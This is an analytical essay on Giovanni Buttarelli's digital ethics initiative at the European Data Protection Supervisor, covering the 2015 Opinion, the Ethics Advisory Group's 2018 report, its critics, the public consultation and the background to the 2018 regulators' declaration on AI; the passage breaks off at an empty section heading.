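# Digital ethics at the European Data Protection Supervisor under Giovanni Buttarelli, and the 2018 declaration on artificial intelligence

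## Buttarelli's case that obeying data protection law is not enough

Giovanni Buttarelli (1957–2019), an Italian judge, was European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) from December 2014 until his death in August 2019. The title refers to both an independent European Union authority and the person who heads it. Buttarelli argued that an organisation could fully obey data protection law and still do wrong with people's data. He used his office to start a discussion of what he called digital ethics, meaning what is right in the use of data and technology beyond what the law requires. The initiative produced an official Opinion in 2015, a report by six outside experts in January 2018, a public consultation, and a world conference of privacy regulators in Brussels in October 2018, which adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in artificial intelligence (AI).

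### The office and the law in 2015

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, before it uses such data. It should collect only the data it needs (data minimisation) and may not reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the original one (purpose limitation). Independent public regulators called data protection authorities enforce these rules in each country or region.

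The EDPS is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. In 2018 it supervised more than 60 of them, including the police agency Europol, according to *European Data Protection Supervisor*, its short profile for the Brussels conference. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EDPS can investigate complaints, warn and sanction the body responsible, and refer a case to the EU's Court of Justice. It has no such power over private companies, which answer to national authorities, and it can only advise the EU's lawmakers. Its Opinions on digital ethics were not binding.

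Before taking office as Supervisor, Buttarelli was secretary general of the Italian data protection authority from 1997 to 2009 and then Assistant Supervisor at the EDPS, according to Roberto Zicari's interview with him, *On European Data Protection* (2019).

In 2015 the main EU data protection law was still a directive from 1995, but its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was nearly ready. The European Commission had proposed it in January 2012, and the European Parliament and the Council of national governments had each settled on a position by June 2015. The three then negotiated from 24 June to 15 December, according to *EU General Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing by the Greens/EFA political group in the Parliament. The GDPR kept the older principles and extended them to any company offering goods or services in Europe, wherever it was based. It gave people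 a right to move their data from one service to another, required designers to build data protection into products, and raised the penalties. Article 51 of the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires every member state to have at least one independent supervisory authority. The regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018.

The EDPS had no seat in the negotiations, but in July 2015 Buttarelli sent the negotiators article-by-article advice in the EDPS's *Europe's big opportunity* (2015). Its proposed text was almost 30% shorter than the average of the three versions under negotiation. He expected the next major revision perhaps only in the late 2030s, long after AI and biometric systems would have merged with the data economy. A law in force for that long was bound to face practices its drafters had never seen. He therefore wanted the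 reform to start from the dignity of the individual, which in his view went beyond "questions of mere legal compliance". The Opinion on ethics followed within seven weeks.

### The 2015 Opinion

Buttarelli wrote in *Towards a new digital ethics*, the EDPS's Opinion 4/2015, that "in today's digital environment, adherence to the law is not enough". He signed the opinion on 11 September 2015. He began with technology, first describing big data, the practice of combining huge volumes of information from many sources and analysing them, often with self-learning algorithms, to predict what people will do. He then turned to the "Internet of Things", everyday objects with an internet connection, which forecasters expected to grow in number from 4.8 billion in 2015 to 25 billion by 2020. After that he covered "smart" homes and offices, cloud computing, business models that depend on personal data,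 and drones and driverless cars.

AI came last on the list, after the 3D printing of human tissue, under a heading for trends with a potentially larger but more distant effect. Buttarelli gave it one paragraph. He described computers that teach themselves tasks from large data sets, observed that social media users supply such data already labelled, and called for the consequences to be considered now. AI later became the centre of the initiative.

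Buttarelli argued that all these technologies strained rules that assume data use is limited and visible. Purpose limitation assumes that whoever collects data knows at the time what it will be used for. But big data is valuable because companies can combine and reuse information for purposes nobody foresaw, and they justified doing so with long privacy policies that few people could follow. Consent assumes a free and informed choice, but by 2015 people had to disclose personal information to shop, deal with public offices or keep up a social life, and it was becoming harder to refuse. Removing names from the data helped less than it seemed to. Buttarelli cited a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together would probably identify 87% of the US population.

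Buttarelli thought data protection principles had proved able to protect people, but he asked whether applying them was still enough. He also thought that a company that had obtained blanket consent remained answerable for what it did with the data.

His remedy was a "big data protection ecosystem" with four parts. Regulators would enforce the coming rules consistently and work with competition and consumer authorities, since control over large volumes of data also brings market power. Controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, would have less paperwork but more responsibility, with internal policies, audits and evidence of compliance. Engineers would build privacy into systems from the start. One suggestion was to label every unit of personal data with the protection it required.

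The fourth part was the individual, who needed ways to contest the results of algorithms. Buttarelli pointed to a US study of almost 3,000 credit reports, which found a 26% rate of errors serious enough to affect a consumer's credit score. He also favoured the right to take data to a competing service, and personal data stores, in which people would keep their own data and decide who could see which parts.

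Some writers wanted to go further and make people the owners of their data, so that they could at least sell it at a fair price. Buttarelli agreed that the existing trade did not pay people fairly, but he rejected ownership. He argued that absolute control is hard to guarantee, because the public interest and other people's rights also count. More fundamentally, personal information has "an intrinsic link to individual personalities", and EU data protection law does not provide for people to waive their right to its protection. Someone who hands over personal data still has rights over how it is used, unlike someone who sells a car and gives up all claim to it.

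That reasoning rests on dignity, which Buttarelli placed "at the heart of a new digital ethics". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. He treated dignity as both a right in itself and the foundation of other rights, including privacy and data protection. Treating a person as a tool for someone else's purposes, which lawyers and philosophers call objectification, violates that person's dignity. Buttarelli saw that danger in profiling, in which companies combine the traces people leave online, sort those people into categories in real time, and use the categories to make important decisions about them without their knowledge. He used genetic data as a model of law and ethics working together. Lawmakers regulate this data, but ethics committees also weigh the wider effects of its use, because one person's genes reveal facts about parents and children.

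The Opinion closed with a plan for an ethics board at the EDPS. Its members were to come from philosophy, sociology, psychology, technology and economics, and to deliberate with "maximum transparency". The board became the Ethics Advisory Group, which started work in 2016.

Dignity may not have added much to the four-part scheme. In *Some Reflections on Dignity as an Alternative Legal Concept in Data Protection* (2018), Anne de Hingh argued that the Opinion promised a new approach but confirmed the old one. The argument depends on two meanings of dignity. Dignity as empowerment supports a person's free choices, while dignity as constraint rules out some transactions, such as selling organs, even when everyone involved agrees to them. In de Hingh's reading, Buttarelli used only the first meaning and so returned to autonomy and accountability, which the GDPR was already based on.

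De Hingh illustrated the difference with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of up to 87 million people by paying Facebook users a dollar or two to take a personality quiz. De Hingh thought the unease would remain even if everyone had known and agreed, because the wrong lay in turning such information into a product to be sold.

This criticism is largely right about the Opinion's proposals, since accountability, portability and privacy by design were all in the draft GDPR. It is less fair to the passage on ownership, where Buttarelli used dignity to limit what people may do with their own data. But he set no limit on the trade itself, so the objection partly stands. He came closer to setting one in 2019, when he told Zicari that facial recognition, autonomous weapons and smart glasses might call for a general ban unless they brought society a clear benefit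 under clear controls.

### "Before, during and after the law"

By 2018 the GDPR was in place and Buttarelli had to explain what it lacked. That January, at the annual Computers, Privacy & Data Protection (CPDP) conference in Brussels, he conceded to sceptical colleagues that there was a "GDPR ethics" in the ideas of accountability and fairness. But he complained that the regulation is reactive, adapting to technology and reducing the risks to individuals without offering a project for the kind of society people might want (Buttarelli, 2018, *Values and Shifts in the Digital Age*).

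Buttarelli (2018) made the argument most fully in *Choose Humanity*, his speech opening the public session of the world conference of regulators on 24 October 2018. He described ethics as the sense of right and wrong that everyone has, often without being aware of it. Laws set a minimum standard, he said, and good practice goes beyond it. The GDPR refers to ethics only three times, in connection with particular professions such as research. He did not blame its drafters, because he thought any law, however comprehensive, would have such limits.

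Buttarelli said that ethics comes "before, during and after the law". It guides the people who draft a law, then helps those who interpret it and fills gaps in the text. Afterwards, it gives people grounds to challenge the law and have it changed. He reminded his audience that slavery was once legal, and that child labour and censorship are still legal in many countries.

The historical examples show that something legal can still be wrong, which few of his critics would have disputed. The middle stage is harder to defend. If a regulator uses ethics to fill a gap in the law, a company may reasonably ask whose ethics. Buttarelli himself said that there was no consensus on digital ethics in Europe, let alone worldwide, and he offered the conference as a way to build one. Until that consensus existed, a regulator could not use his formula to decide a disputed case.

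Buttarelli's second argument in the speech was about harm to groups. The GDPR gives rights to individuals, who can ask to see a file, correct it or object to its use. Buttarelli thought it had less to offer as data processing came to affect the collective interest. He expected the conference to discuss social polarisation, the concentration of power, and societies in which algorithms score and classify everyone. A voter, for example, can have an inaccurate profile corrected and still live in an electorate that targeted messages have divided. "Perhaps ethics will fill that void", he said. His diagnosis is persuasive, but it does not show that ethics is the remedy, since other laws could fill the same void. In 2015 Buttarelli had called for joint work with competition and consumer authorities.

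Buttarelli gave several examples of lawful practices that he thought were wrong, from armed drones to the carbon emissions of blockchains. In one, employers track and record every movement of their warehouse staff, and machines guide the workers from shelf to shelf "according to a logic, which makes sense only to the machine". He called these workers the "robotised humans" of today, and contrasted their situation with the attention lawmakers were giving to future rights for robots.

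A lawyer reviewing such a system would ask whether the employer had a legal ground for the tracking, had informed the workers, and collected no more data than it needed. An employer might meet all these requirements and still use people as parts of a machine, which is objectification in the sense of the 2015 Opinion. Buttarelli said that such practices call dignity into question "even if lawful", but he did not establish that they are lawful. De Hingh points out that Article 88 of the GDPR provides for specific national rules on employees' data, with measures to safeguard their "human dignity". The law on workplace data therefore already included dignity, the value Buttarelli wanted to bring in from ethics.

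His example of criminal sentencing software has a similar problem. Defendants face life-changing decisions based on criteria they cannot see, and vendors have refused to disclose them, claiming intellectual property. The secrecy may be legal, but the objection to it is that defendants get little or no due process, and lawyers can argue that without appealing to ethics.

### What the critics said

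Buttarelli spoke openly about the resistance he met. Before the conference he told Angelique Carson, in *EDPS*, an interview for an association of privacy professionals, that colleagues had asked why he was raising ethics in the year of the GDPR. In the October speech he listed more serious suspicions. Some regulators feared that ethics would be a "Trojan Horse" that weakened laws such as the GDPR from the inside. Some companies feared "gold plating", meaning extra burdens on top of their legal duties. Others welcomed ethics because they thought it was flexible and vague enough to let them dilute their responsibilities. Still others saw a chance to loosen controls on intelligence and police agencies.

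Buttarelli answered, "None of these interpretations reflect what I had in mind". This is credible as a statement about his motives, but the regulators were worried about what other people would do with the idea. Buttarelli (2018) returned to the issue the next day in *Closing Speech of Public Session*, saying that ethics is not, "nor should it ever be, an alternative to the law". He wanted ethics to help people uphold the spirit of the law as well as its letter. This rules out the Trojan horse in principle, but it gave regulators nothing they could use against a company that cited its ethics programme to put off a legal duty.

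Buttarelli gave inconsistent answers to companies that feared new burdens. In January he denied trying to complement the GDPR with a new set of rules, but by the time Carson interviewed him he thought that "perhaps we may complement existing laws". He was also inconsistent about how much ethics the GDPR contained. In October 2018 he said that its makers had not thought about ethics when they drafted it, but in March 2019 he told Zicari that its ethical principles made it future-proof for at least 15 years. Both statements can be true if the drafters wrote ethical principles into the law without naming them as such, but then the gap that digital ethics had to fill looks smaller than it did in the speech.

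Buttarelli said it was hollow for a company to call itself ethical without thoroughly understanding what that meant, and that self-regulation alone was no solution. But he declined to say what a digital ethics should contain, so as not to prejudice the debate. This restraint suited a conference host, but it meant he did not answer the charge that his own position was vague. The public session closed without official conclusions.

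Ben Wagner (2018) generalised this suspicion in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, arguing that much talk of ethics in technology policy gives governments and companies an easy alternative to regulation. "Ethics washing" is a common name for using ethical language to avoid or delay binding rules. Wagner's corporate example was Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of its ethics team blamed the British government for this and stressed how ethically the company behaved.

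The public example was the European Commission, which planned to derive ethical guidelines for AI from the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not enforce the Charter instead. Rights lose their force when they are recast as ethical commitments, because nobody can go to court over them. If the Commission intends to legislate only once the guidelines have failed, the rights will become binding only after companies have violated them often and publicly.

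Wagner did not name Buttarelli, but proposed six tests that a serious ethical framework should pass: early and regular involvement of outsiders, independent external oversight, transparent decisions, a stable and justified list of values, no substitution of ethics for fundamental rights, and a clear account of what happens when ethical commitments and law conflict. Buttarelli's project does well on involving outsiders, with its external experts, consultation and open conference. It also meets, in words, the test of not substituting ethics for rights. He told Zicari again in March 2019 that ethics was no substitute for clear and well-enforced legislation, and he warned about China's social credit system, which he thought seemed to put an "ethical" notion of trustworthiness above the rule of law. His case falls short on listing values and on handling conflicts with the law. He gave no list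 of values in the speech, and his phrase "before, during and after the law" does not settle what a company should do when ethics and law conflict.

Wagner's later work comes closer to Buttarelli on the principle but moves further from him on who should act. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, called ethics the law's "critical best friend", a role much like the one Buttarelli had in mind. Their model was medicine in Britain, where professional bodies and lay members work out standards together within outer limits set by courts and legislation. They concluded that public bodies should encourage professions to write ethical frameworks but should not write them themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with a data protection authority leading a debate on digital ethics. Buttarelli would have replied, as he said in October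 2018, that regulators cannot safeguard human rights in the digital age without a coherent ethical framework. This is a reasonable argument for an authority to use ethics in its own decisions, but a weaker one for it to lead the ethical judgement of others.

Closing the CPDP conference on 1 February 2019, Buttarelli (2019) recalled in *CPDP 2019* that on the same day in 1865 Abraham Lincoln had signed the Thirteenth Amendment, which outlawed slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States. He said the task now was to abolish "digital servitude", in which companies mine people for their data and feed them information that an algorithm has selected to steer their behaviour for the benefit of a few powerful players.

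Later that month the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, replied with an open letter, *Where Ethics Meets Data Protection*. ITIF accused him of equating targeted advertising with the abduction, torture and murder of millions of people, and of a moral absolutism that ends debate by casting opponents as repugnant. It also asked why, if online data collection really is on a par with slavery, anyone would regulate the industry instead of outlawing it.

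The letter left out the middle of the passage it quoted from Buttarelli. There he had cited US case law on coerced service, the Charter's article against slavery and forced labour, and an EU directive on human trafficking that covers the abuse of "a position of vulnerability". He was building an analogy from legal definitions of servitude, and he did not say that the two wrongs were equally grave. The analogy is still poor, because those definitions depend on coercion, deception or abuse of power for the purpose of exploitation, and he asserted, but did not show, that users are in that position. He then invoked Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, which made the comparison hard to read as a technical one.

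Buttarelli made no known public reply to ITIF. The letter's question about outlawing the industry most needed an answer, because his own view had shifted. In July 2015 he had told the GDPR's negotiators that the problem was "not targeted advertising or the practice of profiling", but the lack of meaningful information about how the algorithms worked. If that was still the problem in 2019, greater transparency would solve it, and "servitude" was the wrong word. If companies were exploiting people whether or not they understood the algorithm, he needed to say which practices the law should forbid, but he named none in the speech.

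## The Ethics Advisory Group and its 2018 report

Buttarelli created the Ethics Advisory Group on 3 December 2015, about twelve weeks after the Opinion that had promised it. His decision, the EDPS's *Establishing an external advisory group on the ethical dimensions of data protection* (2016), limited the group to six members, with a term from February 2016 to January 2018. Members received travel expenses but no pay. They could not have conflicts of interest arising from ties to organisations with a political or economic stake in their conclusions. Buttarelli asked them to analyse the ethics of data protection, test their assumptions on a critical audience and produce at least two public reports. They were to make recommendations only if the EDPS requested them.

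J. Peter Burgess, who works on the theory and ethics of security at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, chaired the group. Luciano Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, and Jeroen van den Hoven was professor of ethics and technology at Delft. Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal scholar at Namur, studies how algorithms are used to govern people. Aurélie Pols, an economist and statistician, ran a data consultancy in Spain. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had worked at Microsoft since 2006, which is in some tension with the rule on conflicts of interest.

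*Towards a digital ethics* (2018), the final report of the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group, lists only four of the group's six members as authors: Burgess, Floridi, Pols and van den Hoven. They thanked the other two, Lanier and Rouvroy, for "valuable advice and contributions" but did not explain why those two weren't listed as authors.

The group met nine times from March 2016 and held two workshops. Buttarelli hosted the meetings but did not take part. At the first workshop, on 31 May 2016, the four people who would later write the report led discussions with data protection specialists on digital ethics, human dignity, the direction of innovation, and the relation between ethics and law. By October the members were asking whether complying with the GDPR protects individuals or only reduces the risks to organisations, according to two blog posts by Buttarelli (EDPS, *An ethical approach to fundamental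 rights*). Floridi moderated the second workshop, on 18 May 2017, which brought in data scientists and engineers, according to its programme (EDPS, *Data Driven Life*, 2017).

Buttarelli wrote in the blog that he expected an interim report in 2017. The EDPS's September 2018 account of the initiative mentions the two workshops and one final report.

### Questions instead of rules

After the workshops the group agreed to concentrate on metaethics, which it defined as the study of the cultural, social and political conditions behind standards of conduct, rather than on normative ethics, which sets those standards. It concluded that its task was not "to define the rights and wrongs of navigating the digital ecosystem". The members asked what it means to make an ethical claim when algorithms make decisions and companies collect personal data on an enormous scale.

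The Ethics Advisory Group also refused to write a checklist, because it thought people who have ticked every box tend to believe they have finished with ethics. It wanted companies and public bodies to keep thinking about the effects of their technology, including those their own guidelines don't cover.

Philosophers usually use "metaethics" more narrowly, for questions such as whether moral claims can be true and what makes them true. Much of the report is closer to social theory. The group also made moral judgements throughout, though it did not turn them into instructions. It wrote that credit and social scores "must be open to negotiation or contestation", and it rejected the ownership of personal data.

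When Buttarelli introduced the report on 25 January 2018, he said he was looking for "a sort of digital Hippocratic Oath" that practitioners and "patients" alike could understand, but the report contains no such oath.

### From a risk society to a scored society

The group described seven shifts that digital technology had brought about:

- **From the individual to the digital subject.** Organisations learn who someone is from a profile more than from meeting the person.
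- **From analogue to digital life.** Experience becomes a set of data, detached from its social and historical setting.
- **From governance by institutions to "governmentality through data".** Citizens can hold a parliament to account, but they may not notice a system that uses data about their behaviour to nudge their choices.
- **From a risk society to a scored society.** Organisations assess each individual separately, where they once pooled people with similar risks.
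- **From human autonomy to the convergence of humans and machines.** Devices shape how their users perceive the world, and some machines replace human agents.
- **From individual to distributed responsibility.** So many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who should answer for it. The group insisted that making algorithms more transparent never reduces human responsibility.
- **From criminal justice to pre-emptive justice.** Police use data to predict where crimes will happen and who will commit them, and act before there is an offence to investigate.

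Insurance is the clearest example of how scoring can affect people. Suppose 100 households each face a possible loss of €10,000, and an insurer knows from experience that about ten of them will suffer it each year. The insurer cannot tell which ten, so every household pays €1,000, leaving aside costs and profit. Better data then allow the insurer to separate 50 households with a 2% risk from 50 with an 18% risk. Total expected losses are still €100,000, but the safer households now pay €200 each and the riskier ones €1,800. With perfect prediction, 90 households would pay nothing and the other ten would each pay the full €10,000, so those ten would no longer have insurance.

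In the original pool, the lucky pay for the unlucky because nobody knows in advance which households will be unlucky. The Ethics Advisory Group argued that individual pricing threatens this solidarity, and with it the "social contract that makes us a society".

The argument is strong for risks that people cannot control, such as an inherited disease, but weaker for reckless driving, where many people would think it fair for the driver to pay more. Insurers also sorted customers by age and address long before big data, so some individual pricing is compatible with a good deal of solidarity. The group should have said which differences in risk a society ought to share. In its passage on finance, it even came close to the usual case for individual pricing, suggesting that transparency could lead people to take responsibility for their choices and so produce "a more ethically balanced equilibrium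 of resources".

### Eight values and the limits of ownership

The group's report named eight values: dignity, freedom, autonomy, solidarity, equality, democracy, justice and trust. Buttarelli gave no such list in his October speech. Most of the eight come from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group paired each value with digital threats. Profiling, for instance, undermines dignity when organisations treat people as "temporary aggregates of data". Targeted political messages weaken autonomy. Law firms harm justice if they use predicted case outcomes to decide whom to represent.

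Trust has a less distinguished history. *Towards a Digital Ethics* observes that the European Commission tends to invoke it when the public resists a new technology. It also notes that people need access to personal data to keep track of one another's reputations, so building trust can mean giving up privacy. Privacy is missing from the report's list of values, which is odd for a group advising a data protection authority. The report does not rank the values or explain how to settle conflicts between them.

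The group's examples from humanitarian work suggest why it was reluctant to write a checklist, and they are its best evidence against one. An agency may want to confirm where a prisoner of war is, but contacting the family can put people at risk. Maps used to evacuate refugees can also help an armed group attack them. In Senegal, mobile phone data supplied for a development project left vulnerable populations more exposed. The group concluded that ethical questions in this field have to be decided case by case. Agencies would still need some way to decide them.

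The most practical part of the report concerns design for values, the speciality of van den Hoven's institute, Delft Design for Values, which publicised the report in *New EU Report Addressing Design for Values in the Digital Age* (2018). Design for values means raising moral questions at the start of a project, when changes are still cheap. A good design may then remove an apparent dilemma, for example by making a system more transparent without revealing confidential information. The report acknowledges that there is no guarantee of finding such a design, and it does not describe one that had worked.

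The group agreed with Buttarelli, who had rejected property in personal data because such data is linked to the personality. It added the argument that the "my" in "my data" is like the "my" in "my hands", not the "my" in "my car", which a person can sell without becoming someone else.

The group also argued that if people may sell their data, those who would rather not may have to sell as well or be at a disadvantage. A driver who refuses to let an insurer track the car, for instance, may pay more once other drivers have accepted tracking in return for a discount. Unlike the comparison with hands, this argument explains why one person's sale is not a private matter. But the group wrote only that personal data should not be "merely commercialised", which leaves room for some trade without specifying how much. De Hingh's objection that Buttarelli set no limit on the trade itself therefore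 applies to the group too.

The report closes with five "directions", none of which sets out specific steps for companies or regulators. Two are the principles that human dignity remains inviolable in the digital age and that personhood is inseparable from personal data. The other three are warnings that digital technologies may weaken democratic government, that data processing may create new forms of discrimination, and that the data trade may shift value from people to their data.

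### Does the report supplement the law?

In the preface to its report, the Ethics Advisory Group asked whether people would now expect a new ethics of data protection to fill gaps in the law with more flexible rules that are harder to enforce. The group answered "Not at all" and wrote that the report "neither supersedes nor supplements the law". In chapter 3, however, it called ethical reflection "a means to fill critical gaps in existing legal regulations".

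The two statements are easier to reconcile if the group meant to fill the gaps with concepts and arguments, not rules. The report's introduction supports this reading, since it offers "interpretive tools" for problems that lawmakers could not foresee. Floridi was making a similar distinction elsewhere at the time between "hard" ethics, which shapes the law, and "soft" ethics, which works over and above good existing law and helps people interpret it. But anything that works over and above the law and fills its gaps supplements it, so the group would have been more accurate to say that it proposed no new legal duties.

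In its discussion of health research, *Towards a Digital Ethics* calls informed consent an inadequate safeguard where anonymity is no longer secure, and suggests that "some form of tacit or broad agreement" might support it. The GDPR does not accept silence as consent. The report does not propose replacing legal consent, but a hospital looking for an easier standard could quote this passage.

### The critics

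Carissa Véliz, a philosopher then at Oxford, called the report "a missed opportunity" in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019). There had been hopes in 2016 that the group would produce guidelines or recommendations for better digital practice, but Véliz wrote that it instead produced reflections on social change that were "only vaguely related to ethics".

Véliz took medical ethics as her model. Doctors had followed the advice to do no harm for centuries, but the field developed fully only from the 1970s, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left people with syphilis untreated for four decades. Codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki shaped practice around the world, though they were not legally binding. Hospitals set up ethics committees, and Véliz wanted every technology company to have one, with the power to block grossly unethical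 projects.

The group could reply that nobody had asked it for a code, since the EDPS decision required recommendations only on request. Its objection to checklists is less effective against Véliz, because medical codes did not end ethical reflection in hospitals, where committees still had to apply them to individual cases. The group also encouraged companies to generate "their own guidelines", although, as Véliz pointed out, companies can write vague principles and change them whenever they like. Her medical analogy also has a weakness, because a professional code gets much of its force from the threat of losing a licence, and licensing generally depends on law. Still, the demand for something usable was reasonable. In October 2018, nine months after the group had declined to write a code, Buttarelli himself called for "a clear and sustainable moral code".

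A different worry was that ethics would be used where law should apply. Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020), in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, described a spread of ethics boards, guidelines and experts across EU policy and counted the group as part of it. They noted that legal institutions were themselves leading the trend and warned that it could weaken existing legal safeguards.

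Van Dijk and Casiraghi's clearest evidence comes from EU research funding, where a guidance note presented legal requirements, such as an assessment of the risks of data processing, as "ethics issues". A reviewer trained in philosophy might then check a legal document without the skills to judge it, and a strict legal test could become a lenient ethical one. They also questioned the common claim that ethics can keep up with technology when the law cannot. They noted that the group itself had written in its report that technology was forcing people to rethink values such as autonomy and dignity. If so, ethics can fall behind too. Ethics also lacks the democratic mandate of legislation and the procedural checks of the courts.

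The group had conceded the point about speed when it wrote that ethics would need to adapt. It has a better defence against the charge of displacing the law, because it made no rules and left enforcement to the GDPR, but this was what Véliz complained about. A more usable code would have satisfied her, but it would have given van Dijk and Casiraghi more reason to ask who had authorised six experts to write it. The research example also concerns the Commission's procedures, and they did not show that the group's report had weakened any legal safeguard, though the phrase about "critical gaps" does describe the practice they feared.

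In *Making sense of data ethics*, Gry Hasselbalch (2019) asked whose interests such projects serve. She drew on policy documents, conversations with nine officials and politicians, and her own part in several initiatives, including the Danish government's expert committee. She traced the fashion for data ethics to the struggle over the GDPR. Privacy experts and national commissioners had drafted the 1995 directive without businesses taking part, but companies, campaigners and American officials all lobbied over its successor. In her account, the ethics initiatives that followed continued this bargaining. European policymakers used them to defend what they saw as European values against large technology companies, and no definition of data ethics was neutral between the parties.

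Hasselbalch thought these initiatives could complement the law. She mentioned the group's report only in passing, but her analysis fits it well. The group professed a belief in universal human values, but took its list of them from European texts and described data protection as "a project of European values". It regarded the problems as global, citing social scoring in China, biometric identification in India and the weakening of privacy rules in the United States, but noted that the EDPS's strategy was for the EU to lead the conversation about them.

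The group could claim independence, since its members were unpaid and Buttarelli did not attend its meetings. Those arrangements protect a committee against pressure from a funder, but they do not make it representative. Most members were academics, and none came from a trade union or a consumer organisation.

### The public consultation

The EDPS tried to widen the debate with a public consultation from 15 June to 15 July 2018. Anyone could reply, even people who had only begun to think about the subject, according to the call reproduced in DIMT's *Public consultation on digital ethics*. Most of the twelve questions were open-ended, and several were about the group's report. The EDPS's *Public Consultation on Digital Ethics* (2018) summarised the 76 responses, which came from companies, health bodies, researchers, public administrations, civil society and individuals, including two artists.

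Of the 76 respondents, 63 said they were dealing with ethical challenges or planning to, but only 37 had policies or procedures for ethical assessment. Another 19 were considering them, 15 thought them unnecessary and five did not answer. The gap between the 63 and the 37 supports Véliz's case for guidance that organisations can apply.

Forty-seven of the 68 respondents who answered the question said they had experienced the shifts described in the group's report. Privacy4Cars, which makes privacy tools for car users, saw an example of the "scored society" in insurers' use of algorithms to classify customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, described courts replacing money bail with risk scores that entrenched old discrimination.

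Another set of answers supports part of van Dijk and Casiraghi's argument. The EDPS asked what ethical challenges organisations faced, and expressly included those unrelated to technology. Every reply concerned technology, and several respondents already described legal duties as ethical challenges, naming consent, the fair processing of personal data or compliance with the GDPR.

The clearest majority, 86% of respondents, wanted public authorities to play a role in governing digital ethics. Many distrusted self-regulation and cited Cambridge Analytica. But respondents had different roles in mind, such as restraining companies, moderating a public debate or setting a good example, so the figure does not show support for any particular policy.

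These numbers come from 76 people and organisations that chose to answer a regulator's questions about ethics within a month. The EDPS presented its summary as a qualitative overview, but concluded that the "high number of entries" demonstrated widespread interest and that the exercise had "proved demand" for the debate. A self-selected sample of this size cannot establish either claim, partly because those who found the subject pointless had little reason to reply.

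Buttarelli went further in his speech of 24 October, telling the conference that 80% of respondents had said ethics would become "more and more central" to discussions of digital technology, markets and regulation. More than 80% had said only that the ethics of new technology was, or soon would be, on the agenda of their own organisation. He also used the 86% figure to explain what ethics had to do with data protection authorities, although the question had been about public authorities in general. *Time has come to have a code of ethics for digital world*, a report by the news agency Agence Europe, then presented the consultation as confirming his claim that the world urgently needed an ethical consensus.

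## The Brussels conference and the six principles of its AI declaration

The world's privacy regulators adopted the Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence on 23 October 2018, in a closed session of the yearly meeting of the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC). Buttarelli described the consultation results to the public session the next day. The declaration lists things that people who build and use AI should do, a kind of list the Ethics Advisory Group had declined to write.

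### How the regulators decide

Data protection authorities have met every year since 1979, according to an EDPS press release (2018). By 2018 the International Conference connected 119 of them, according to *ICDPPC 2018 Conference Highlights* (2018), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. To join, an authority must be a public body with a legal basis, suitable powers and enough independence. One member hosts each meeting, though in 2018 the EDPS hosted it with the Bulgarian authority.

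Only accredited members and observers may attend the closed session, where members debate and vote on resolutions and declarations. The host can add a public session and run it as it likes, but the Conference does not adopt texts there.

The ICDPPC's *Rules and Procedures* (2017) governed proposals for the Brussels meeting. A proposal needed at least three co-sponsors besides its author, if possible from different regions and legal traditions, and had to arrive six weeks before the meeting. Members tried to reach consensus and otherwise decided by a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Each country had one vote, however many of its authorities attended. Members that belonged to international organisations could vote only if the Conference had given them that right on admission.

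The Conference had no legal status and, according to its rules, "no compelling need" for one in the short term. Its declarations therefore bind nobody, and each member can enforce only the law of its own country or institution. The Conference also required little follow-up. ICDPPC's *Rules and Procedures* (2018), as amended with effect from the day of the Declaration, requires the sponsor of an adopted text to provide a contact point for a year, but only encourages members to report what they have done in response in their own jurisdictions.

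### From Marrakesh to Brussels

The regulators had first discussed AI together two years earlier, in Marrakesh. The agenda in ICDPPC's *38th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2016) set aside three and a half hours on 17 October for robotics and AI. The topics were robots that manipulate people's trust, the duty to explain unpredictable systems, and discrimination.

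Buttarelli's office supplied the background paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, Privacy and Data Protection* (2016). It covered profiling with big data, image recognition, language processing, autonomous machines, self-driving cars and drones, and listed questions for the regulators after each topic. The questions ranged from practical ones, such as whether authorities should employ AI experts to re-create the models they supervise, to more speculative ones, such as whether authorities should own drones to monitor other people's drones.

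The EDPS (2016) pointed out that data protection law applies mainly to controllers, the organisations in charge of the data. Few of its provisions apply to the researchers and engineers who build AI systems, yet privacy by design works only if they take part. The EDPS also doubted that a regulator would learn much by looking inside the "black box" of an algorithm, because people cannot understand most models produced by machine learning. It recommended examining the learning process and the training data instead.

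The paper repeated the 2015 Opinion's claim that obeying the law was not enough. It also suggested that properly assessing AI might lead researchers to use methods other than machine learning, or to use less personal data. The Marrakesh meeting adopted nothing on the subject. ICDPPC's *Communique on the 38th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2016) lists four resolutions, on privacy education, ways of measuring regulation, human rights defenders and cooperation in enforcement.

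The French data protection authority, the CNIL, probably supplied some of the Declaration's wording. French legislation had tasked it with leading a public debate on the ethics of digital technology, and about 3,000 people took part in 45 debates and events in 2017. The CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017) sets out two founding principles drawn from them: fairness, towards communities as well as individual users, and "continued attention and vigilance". The Declaration's first two principles cover the same ground in the same order, and the second begins with the same four words. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin chaired both the CNIL and the International Conference at the time. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it does not prove who drafted which line.

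### Who wrote the text and who adopted it

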